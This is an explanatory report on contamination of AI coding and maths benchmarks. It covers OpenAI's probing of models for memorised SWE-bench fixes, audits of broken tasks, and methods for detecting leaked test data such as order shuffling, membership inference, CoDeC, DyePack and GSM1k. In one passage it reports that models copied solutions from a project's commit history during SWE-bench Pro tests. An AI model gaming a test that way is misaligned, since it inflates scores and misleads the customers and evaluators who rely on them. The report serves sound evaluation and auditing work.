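OpenAI then looked for contamination in a chat version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the ID number, the description, the gold patch and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get the model being tested to reproduce details of the task. It could change its approach after each reply, and could also write the opening words of the other model's answer. The method only involves sending text to a model and reading its replies, so any customer could copy it.

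After each turn, a judge model rated how much information about the task the reply contained beyond what GPT-5 had supplied. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce either the fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks, and it published one transcript for each model.

GPT-5.2's transcript concerns Django's login check, which searched the database for a user even when it had received no username. GPT-5 supplied the task's ID and part of the report's title, saying that the check shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It asked for the full sentence and the fix. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced these lines:

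```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The hint mentions only the username, but the gold patch also checks the password, in exactly these words. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2's training data contained the fix.

GPT-5.2 put the lines of the gold patch in the wrong place, so OpenAI's claim that the model output the exact patch is not quite right. On some websites people log in with an email address, and the site's code may pass it to Django as an email address rather than a username. A line in Django's function then uses the address as the username. The human programmer put the new check after that line, but GPT-5.2 put it before, where the username is still empty, so its version would turn away people with valid passwords. GPT-5.2 did label its answer as approximate. In the real test it would have had the surrounding code and might well have put the lines in the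 right place.

The Claude transcript is only weak evidence that the model had seen the human fix for its test task. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, a library for astronomers, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code beforehand, and a model taking the test would be given them. The transcript shows that Anthropic trained Claude on Astropy's code, which is unsurprising.

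Gemini's response is the most convincing evidence. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of another Django task. Gemini described the bug, which let usernames end in a line break, and wrote out the correct change with the right file and line numbers. The ID includes the change's number on GitHub, so Gemini may have learned the connection there and not from a copy of the benchmark, but in both cases it had the answer before the test began.

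### How much did the scores rise?

These transcripts prove that models had seen particular tasks. They do not give a contamination rate, because OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. It also did not report a comparison with tasks too recent for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often a model can satisfy the judge by guessing well. A model's failure to recall a task also proves little, because having seen a fix may help a model that cannot recite it.

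The effect on scores is just as uncertain. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 passed all of them because of its training data, its score was at least six points too high. If it inferred some of the missing details from conventions in the surrounding code, these tasks inflated its score by less. But exposure may also have helped it with ordinary tasks, where a pass doesn't show whether the model recalled the fix from training or derived it.

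In April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. The model therefore failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had called faulty. Anthropic screened the model's solutions for signs of memorisation and argued that contamination did not explain its improvement. The engineers may have wrongly judged some tasks impossible, or the screening may have missed some memorised solutions. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out.

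OpenAI also competes with two of the companies whose models it questioned, and it chose which transcripts to publish. This is less of a concern because the only evidence that exposure changed a result is about OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, and OpenAI helped create the benchmark it was abandoning.

Ganhotra cites older evidence on the size of the effect, from a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two earlier coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. They found a gap of 32 to 62.5 percent between models' performance on the problems most similar to pretraining data and on those least similar to it. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to control which test problems leak into the training data.

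### An experiment with known copies of a test

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, and the number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162. For the largest model, which trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, one copy made up about 0.02 percent of the text.

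With ten copies or fewer, the models scored barely better than uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, or 2 percent of the largest model's training text, scores rose sharply, and with the most copies they reached the maximum. The same number of copies raised larger models' scores more.

The researchers then reworded the problems without changing the numbers in one version of the test, and changed only the numbers in another. The largest model's score fell to 0.04 percent or less on both, however many copies it had trained on. It had learned to reproduce the solutions, but no mathematics that it could use elsewhere.

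Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss, which is the average penalty per token that a model incurs on the correct solutions. They fitted it with the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing power spent on training and R is the number of copies. The second term shrinks as C grows, so E(R) is the floor that no amount of computing power could get below. With no copies, the floor was 3.594, which corresponds to giving the right next token a probability of about 3 percent. With 316 copies it was 0.0347, or about 97 percent. Almost every model trained with even one copy got below the floor for clean models.

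A single leaked copy measurably lowers the loss well before it raises the score. Taken literally, the results also imply that one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computing power would, but this is an artefact of extrapolating from five tiny models. Today's best models solve competition mathematics, which they could hardly do if they gave the right next token a 3 percent chance, so the lowest loss achievable with more computing power must be much lower than the extrapolation suggests.

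Several things weakened the effect:

- **More fresh text.** The researchers trained some models on up to 16 times the standard amount of text. Heavily contaminated models then got worse at predicting the test solutions, because the copies were a smaller share of what they had learned from.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on MATH's separate practice problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies and harmed those that had seen more, probably by overwriting memorised solutions.
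- **Randomness.** Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in models that had seen 1,000 copies, but only by about 2 in models that had seen ten or fewer.
- **Length.** One wrong token can derail a recitation. A model that gets each token right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-token solution about 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution about 2 percent of the time.

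It is unclear how much of this applies to hosted models, which are vastly larger and train on far more text. *The Contamination Paradox* cites research by Bordt and colleagues in which leaked tests had little or no effect on models trained for as long as commercial ones usually are. One copy of MATH would also make up only about one part in 7 million of a 10-trillion-token training set, compared with one part in 5,000 in the experiment. A single copy of a test therefore probably does little to raise the score of a model like GPT-6 Astra.

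SWE-bench's contamination is worse than a single stray copy of each fix. Every later version of Django contains the fixes, as do other programmers' many copies of it, and release notes and tutorials describe them. The number of copies in the training data is unknown but probably large. To pass a faulty test, a model may need to remember only one name, such as `edit_only`, rather than a 400-token solution.

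Filters do not reliably remove such material. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of all the fine-tuning data and 1 percent of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model with open training data. Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test questions, but the search found many passages that reworded them. The MATH experiment suggests that rewordings help a small model little, but this may not be true of a large one, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test code. Their work shows that a leak can raise a score without raising ability, but not how many points to subtract from a SWE-bench score.

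### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part of Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while Verified had 500 tasks, all in Python. OpenAI had also questioned models about Pro and found fewer and milder cases of recall than for Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

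Providers soon cited Pro scores in their launch announcements in the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* compares that model's 64.3 percent on Pro with 57.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The providers put their doubts about Pro in the small print. Ganhotra found a note beside GPT-5.5's score in April 2026 saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation on Pro, and a footnote in which Anthropic said that its own checks had flagged some of the problems.

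The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026, five months after the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review of every flagged task, five engineers classed 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark.

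OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Many of the faults were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two. Other tests were lax enough to pass incomplete work. The engineers found this fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1 percent.

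The top score is surprisingly high given how many tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3 percent fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count of 249 is right. Lax tests explain some of those passes. For the others, the model must have guessed the unstated detail, remembered it or looked it up.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, dropped Pro from its index of coding tools in mid-June. The Decoder reports that it did so because models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the log of every change to its code. This is cheating during the test, not contamination of the training data, but it inflates scores in the same way.

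Artificial Analysis replaced Pro, one of the three tests behind its ranking, with DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. The change raised OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. A customer choosing the higher-scoring of the two would have picked Claude Code in May and Codex in late June.

### What has replaced it

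DeepSWE was in the index for about four months. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Cognition's FrontierCode replaced it in October 2026, and a harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, followed in November. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and grades each solution on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. The current index averages its results with those from Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has 66 tasks carried out by typing commands, and from 124 questions about how existing code works.

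The leading models still have a lot of room to improve on the new test. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 percent. The test improves on SWE-bench in two ways: Cognition doesn't publish the tasks, and an attempt scores zero if the model looked up the original fix.

However, the projects are public. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve objects to the SWE-bench family because the solutions to tasks taken from GitHub's public history are often already in the training data. The same could be true of FrontierCode. A record of what the model did during the test will show if it opened a web page with the answer, but may not show if it had memorised the answer months earlier. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, so it too has a commercial interest in how the models compare.

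### What to conclude from a published score

A large difference on a public benchmark probably still reflects a real difference in ability. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-4o's 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified and the 81 percent that the best models scored 18 months later. Small differences are very weak evidence, such as Claude Opus 4.7's 6.6-point lead over GPT-5.4 on a benchmark in which about 30 percent of the tasks turned out to be broken. The insurer could reasonably use such scores to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between the models on it.

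Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit trail. This would list the faults reviewers found, the requirements the tests leave unstated and the checks for leaks, and would give a second score on the cleanest tasks. A customer can ask a provider for all of this, and should ask for the same on private benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on its internal Expert-SWE test, against 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the test contains. Keeping a test private protects it from leaks, but customers then have to take the provider's word for the result.

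Trying the shortlisted models on the customer's own work is safer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models at the research group Epoch AI on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

The insurer could collect 100 bugs that its programmers have already fixed in the claims system, whose code and fixes have never been public. If a model that scores 80 percent on a public benchmark fixes 45 of them, contamination may not explain the gap, because the insurer's code may be harder or have worse documentation. But if a model with a lower public score fixes 60 of the same bugs, the insurer should probably choose that one.

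## Testing for contamination by shuffling the order of a test

OpenAI's questioning of models about SWE-bench had no known rate of false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that lets the auditor set a limit on that rate. The test requires only the log-probability the model gives to a piece of text, not the training data or the weights. It is still the clearest attempt to prove contamination from outside. The paper received an honourable mention at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

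### Why the order of the questions matters

Authors usually publish a test as a file of questions, often in an arbitrary order. A model trained on that file has learned to predict the opening words of question 2 right after the last words of question 1, so it will tend to give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. When the order is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect this difference from a model that wasn't trained on the file.

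Statisticians call a set of questions exchangeable if every order of them is equally likely:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π

This is an assumption about how the authors arranged the test, and the model may still predict some orders better than others, such as those that put similar questions together. That does not bias the comparison if the published order is random, because a random order is no more likely than any shuffle to put similar questions together.

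The assumption fails if the order has a pattern. Suppose all the marine questions come first in the loss adjusters' examination. Each marine question makes the next one a little more predictable, so even a model that was not trained on the examination would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one, and the test would wrongly indicate contamination.

### From log-probabilities to a p-value

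The auditor joins the questions into one text in their published order and adds up the log-probabilities of all its tokens to get the text's log-probability. The auditor then shuffles the questions m times and does the same for each shuffled version.

If the model has never seen the test, the published order is just one of m + 1 random orders. It is equally likely to take any rank from first to last, so the chance that it ranks k-th or better is k / (m + 1). If b of the shuffles score at least as high as the published order, its rank is b + 1, which gives

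p = (1 + b) / (m + 1)

This p-value is the probability that the published order of an unseen test would rank at least this high by luck.

Suppose the insurer shuffles the examination 99 times. The published order has a log-probability of −212,340, and the best shuffle has −212,371. No shuffle scores as high as the published order, so b = 0 and p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four shuffles had scored at least as high, p would be 5/100 = 0.05. An insurer that calls a model contaminated whenever p is 0.05 or less will mislabel at most 5 percent of clean models.

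### Splitting the test into shards

With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, however thoroughly the model has memorised the test. A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for an auditor who checks 100 tests, since about one uncontaminated test in 100 will reach it by chance. A p-value of one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, and the model would have to process the whole test for each one. The model must also assign the published order a higher probability than nearly every shuffle, including any to which it assigns a high probability for other reasons.

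Oren and colleagues therefore cut the test into consecutive blocks, called shards, and shuffle the questions only within each block. For shard i they calculate

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

These differences scatter around zero for a clean model, but most are positive for a contaminated one. A t-test checks whether their average is further above zero than scatter alone would produce, using t = s̄ / (σ / √r), where s̄ is the average difference, σ its standard deviation across shards and r the number of shards.

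If the insurer splits 1,000 questions into 50 shards, and the differences average 5 with a standard deviation of 5, then t is 7.1 and p is about 3 in a billion. The basic version with 99 shuffles could not report a p below 0.01 for the same model. The sharded version is more powerful when the auditor needs strong evidence, because it combines 50 comparisons and the published order only has to score above the average shuffle in most of them. For faint traces of contamination, the two versions performed about equally well. The sharded version's false-alarm rate is only approximate, because the t-test assumes that the average across many shards follows a bell curve.

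### What the test caught

To test the method on known contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in ten sets of questions from well-known benchmarks, most with about 1,000 questions or fewer, and shuffled each set beforehand to ensure its order was random.

The test did not detect any of the three sets that appeared once, with sharded p-values between 0.156 and 0.478. It detected all seven that appeared 10, 50 or 100 times. The largest of those seven p-values was 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and five were so small that the computer returned zero. In a follow-up with one, two, four and seven copies, the test first detected some sets at two copies, and the researchers put the threshold for reliable detection at about four.

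The planted copies averaged roughly 70,000 tokens, so ten copies of a set made up only about 0.004 percent of the training data. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, scores rose sharply at about 2 percent. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the order test can evidently detect a leak too small to raise a score. A positive result therefore tells the customer that the model trained on the test, but not whether its score is inflated.

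Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, on eight benchmarks. As a control they added BioMedLM, whose training data consisted only of medical papers and could not have included the questions. Outside MMLU, a large collection of examination questions, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Among 28 such comparisons, a value that low would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the researchers treat the result as borderline.

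On MMLU, the test flagged 14 of the 57 subject files for BioMedLM or GPT-2, neither of which could have trained on them, probably because the questions in those files are not in random order. The researchers dropped the 14 files and combined the results for the rest, which gave p-values of 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. These results fit the mild contamination that LLaMA2's makers had reported, but after such filtering they no longer count as proof. Since about a quarter of the files in this widely used benchmark appear to break the test's assumption of random order, a customer should also test a control model that could not have trained on the benchmark before alleging contamination.

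### Why customers of hosted models can seldom run it

The test needs the log-probability of text that the customer sends in. OpenAI once returned this for its older completion models, but its *Deprecations* page listed the last of them for shutdown on 28 September 2026. Large providers that still return log-probabilities do so only for text the model writes, which excludes the examination because it is in the prompt.

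According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only with the model's reasoning switched off. This lets them get log-probabilities for the output of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, whose reasoning cannot be switched off. The feature has also been unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for more than one candidate token at each position.

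In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that Google's Gemini models would return log-probabilities for the tokens they chose and the main alternatives. But in August 2026 a forum user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why these had disappeared, and learned that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this was intentional. The reply did not cover Gemini 4. Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude, but according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

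A customer could try to recover the missing log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol one token at a time, by sending the text that comes before each token in the examination and reading the log-probability of that token. For an examination of 100,000 tokens, the original order and 99 shuffles would take 10 million requests. The interface also lists only the few most likely tokens, so many values would still be missing, and a chat model would often answer the questions instead of continuing the file.

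A customer that runs a model with downloadable weights can calculate every log-probability the test requires. A provider can too, but it also has the training data and could search that instead.

Even with log-probabilities, the test would miss a lot of contamination, so a negative result would not show that a model is free of it. The model may have learned the questions from pages that present them in a different order, or one at a time, as with the SWE-bench fixes in Django's own code. Later training can also weaken the model's memory of the order. The test also misses paraphrased questions, and Oren and colleagues warn that it does not cover a model that has read the sources used to build the benchmark.

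### Methods that need only the model's answers

Customers can always give a model the first half of a question and ask it to finish it. Oren and colleagues mention a version by Golchin and Surdeanu, in which GPT-4 judges how close the completion is to the original. This method detects contamination only if the model has memorised the text well enough to write it out, and it has no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

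The insurer can make false alarms unlikely by choosing questions with details that nobody could guess. If an old question describes a yacht that sank off Falmouth, and the model supplies the yacht's name and the £17,350 repair bill, the model's training data almost certainly included the question.

*DyePack* (2025) describes a way to detect contamination from a model's answers alone, with a known false-alarm rate, but the test's creators must plant marked items in it before they publish. These items teach an arbitrary response to any model trained on the file, much as a bank hides dye among its notes to mark a robber.

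Suppose the professional body that sets the loss adjusters' examination plants eight such markers and picks the response to each at random from ten options. A clean model has a one in ten chance of matching each marker, so it would match six or more about twice in 100,000 tries. Planting markers is a good idea for new tests, but it cannot help with an examination that has been online for years.

### Membership inference

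Membership inference means guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods rely on the fact that a model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. But it also gives high probabilities to any predictable text, so the methods try to correct for that. One called Zlib compares the model's loss on the text with the text's size after ordinary compression. Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens, because an unseen text should contain more tokens with very low probabilities.

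Researchers usually grade these methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Many earlier studies compared old web pages with pages written after the model's training, so a method could do well just by recognising the age of the writing. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using OLMo 2, a family of models with open training data, and matching the seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. As a check, they trained a classifier on the words alone, without using the model. It scored 0.50, no better than chance.

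Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods for detecting whether a model had seen a text in training, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.68. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, tied for first. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text, which is mildly encouraging for anyone auditing a mathematics benchmark. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen texts, AUC shifted by as much as 0.42, so a method can look excellent or useless depending on the comparison set.

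A score of 0.68 is of little use for judging whether a model has seen a single question. If the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of the unseen questions catches only about 16 percent of the seen ones.

Researchers have done somewhat better with full access to the model. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect which code files a model had trained on. Entrants could inspect the model's internal calculations, and the organisers scored the entries on unseen files and on Mellum, a model they had kept back.

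There were only two entries. The winner, SERSEM, gives more weight to comments, long names and other traces of a human author, and examines the model's internal activations. It scored 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum. The other entry and the organisers' three standard methods all scored between 0.563 and 0.613. The losing team had measured 0.66 for its method on StarCoder2-3B, but the method scored 0.591 in the final.

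SERSEM's lead may partly reflect how the organisers chose the files. To remove obvious clues, they trained a classifier to tell seen from unseen files by their words, and kept only the files it got wrong. But anyone who reversed that classifier's answers would separate the remaining files perfectly. A method tuned on the labelled practice files could have learned some of this reversed pattern, which would have carried over to the Mellum files because the organisers built them in the same way. Katzy and colleagues do not report how well a word-only classifier did on the final files, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.77 comes from the model's memory.

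### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA took a different approach in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. Their method, CoDeC, measures how a model's confidence in one question changes when another question from the same test precedes it. An unfamiliar test usually becomes easier to predict after an example, because the example shows the style and format. A model that trained on the test has already learned the style, and the extra question may disrupt its recall.

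For each question x, CoDeC calculates

Δ(x) = log p(x after another question) − log p(x alone)

using the average log-probability per token. The contamination score is the share of questions for which Δ is negative. If the insurer ran CoDeC on 500 examination questions and confidence fell on 430 of them, the score would be 86 percent. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80 percent as a red flag, and recommend comparing several models on the same test, because unseen but very varied tests can score as high as 60 percent.

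On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9 percent, compared with 89.6 percent for Zlib. However, the seen datasets were mostly large training collections, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites. These are much easier to tell apart than two halves of the same benchmark when the model trained on only one of them.

CoDeC also reacts to text that resembles the training data. After the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was high on MMLU questions it had never seen, and training on altered versions of the questions raised the score on the originals. CoDeC can therefore catch paraphrases that the order test would miss, but a high score does not prove that the test itself was in the training data.

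The table compares the access each method needs.

| Method | Access needed | Available for GPT-6 Astra? | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order shuffling | Log-probabilities of the customer's own text | No | The model trained on the test in its published order |
| Zlib, Min-K% and similar methods | Log-probabilities of the customer's own text | No | A weak hint about a single question |
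| CoDeC | Log-probabilities of the customer's own text | No | The model trained on the test or on something like it |
| SERSEM | The model's internal activations | No | A somewhat stronger hint about a single file |
| Completing a half-given question | The model's answers | Yes | The model saw the question, if nobody could guess the missing half |
| DyePack | The model's answers, on a test with planted markers | Yes, for such tests | The model trained on the marked test |

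### How often the methods are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models, under conditions closer to a real audit. The other two methods combine many weak membership signals into one verdict on a whole dataset. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with similar questions that the model has definitely not seen. For auditors who have no such questions, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write imitations.

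Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60 percent) were correct. The totals below combine the separate experiments, with inconclusive verdicts counted as wrong.

| Method | Pythia models, samples of training text | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | Not tested | 25 of 47 (53%) |
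| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 (49%) |

CoDeC labelled all 32 Pythia samples "trained". Half of them were training text, so its 16 correct verdicts don't show that it can tell training text from other text. NVIDIA's researchers could fairly reply that they never designed it to separate two halves of the same collection. But a customer needs that distinction to find out whether a model was trained on the actual test questions or only on the practice questions published with them.

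Post-Hoc Dataset Inference showed the opposite tendency. Twelve of its 13 correct verdicts on OLMo 2 were that the model had not trained on the benchmark. It learned to write imitations from only 2,000 documents, and these were so poor that a classifier could spot them without using the audited model. With imitations based on far more text, its correct verdicts on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 of 32, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

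LLM Dataset Inference did best, but it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that these errors arose because the practice questions differ from the test questions in style or difficulty. An insurer that compared the 2015 loss adjusters' examination with one written last month would run the same risk, because examiners' habits change in a decade.

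The method also failed to detect a set of American medical licensing questions in any of the seven medical models that had trained on them.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, whose training data is not public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged Qwen and Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not Gemma. The researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma on those problems. The negative result is weak support for this, because the method had just missed seven medical models. All three families have downloadable weights, so the study could not show how well the methods work on the largest hosted models.

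### How much a clean result is worth

An auditor who finds nothing should be able to state how large a leak the method would have found. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that an audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting, if it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

α ≈ 2.49 / (e √m)

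Here m is the number of questions, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. A method with an AUC of 0.68 has an e of about 0.66, again assuming bell curves of equal width. With 1,000 questions, it would probably detect a leak only if at least 12 percent were in the training data. With 100 questions, the threshold is 38 percent. An insurer with a 100-question examination could therefore get a clean result even if a third of the questions were in the training data.

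The formula is a rough guide and can be too optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose the number of questions for nine audits, it failed in all nine, and they had to simulate the whole audit to get reliable numbers. Estimating e also requires some questions known to be in the model's training data and others known not to be, and the customer of a closed model rarely has both. The customer can still try several plausible values of e and see how the answer changes.

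A provider could measure e properly, because it knows what it trained on. If OpenAI told the insurer that it had found no contamination in a benchmark, the insurer should ask what share of the questions would have had to leak for OpenAI's method to detect the leak.

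## Measuring inflation with a newly written test

OpenAI showed that models had seen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but not how many points this had added to their scores. A customer without access to the training data or log-probabilities can often estimate that number by writing new questions of the same kind, which the model cannot have seen, and measuring how much worse the model does on them than on the original ones.

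### What a single score leaves open

Suppose a hosted model scores 74 percent on the old examination for loss adjusters. That score is a weighted average:

S = c · a(seen) + (1 − c) · a(unseen)

Here S is the score, c is the share of questions the model saw in training, a(seen) is its accuracy on those questions, and a(unseen) is its accuracy on the rest. The insurer wants to know a(unseen) because the claims it receives will be new to the model.

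The insurer knows only S, and many combinations of the other three numbers produce it. If the model had seen 40 percent of the questions, and got 95 percent of those and 60 percent of the others right, it would score 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74. If it had seen 10 percent, and got 92 percent of those and 72 percent of the others right, it would also score 0.1 × 92 + 0.9 × 72 = 74. The leak added 14 points in the first case and 2 in the second.

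On a newly written test c is zero, so the score directly estimates a(unseen). If the model gets 60 percent on a new test that is as hard as the old one, its old score of 74 percent was inflated by 14 points. The insurer still doesn't know c, but it can calculate a minimum. The inflation equals c · [a(seen) − a(unseen)], and a(seen) cannot exceed 100 percent, so the difference in brackets is at most 40 points and c is at least 14/40, or 35 percent.

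### How Scale AI copied a famous test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. It became one of the most quoted tests of mathematical reasoning, and by 2024 many people suspected that models had trained on it. To check, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI wrote a new version called GSM1k, which they describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

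Scale AI paid people in the United States $20 to $25 an hour to write the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took that many steps. In one of the new problems, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price to sell them at to make a $24 profit.

Reviewers checked each problem, and then other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, Scale AI discarded the problem. Of the 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this step and a final audit. The researchers then dropped 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because arithmetic with large numbers is harder for models. The remaining 1,205 problems cost about $180,000, or $150 each.

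To check that the two tests matched, the researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. The participants chose correctly 21.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In another check, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.

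The table gives some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
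| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern less consistently. The largest drop was 8 points. The paper's first preprint put it at 13 percent, and people still quote that figure, including Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*.

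The gaps also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. With a differently worded prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro's drop grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. DeepSeek's small mathematics model rose from 18.7 to 76.0 percent on GSM8K, and went from scoring 3 points higher on the new problems than on GSM8K to scoring 6 points lower. The scoring program took the last number in each answer, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the model laid it out differently. A customer should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before trusting any gap.

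### Why the leading models hardly dropped

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The leading companies may have been more careful to keep test questions out of their training data, or their models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers prefer the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models.

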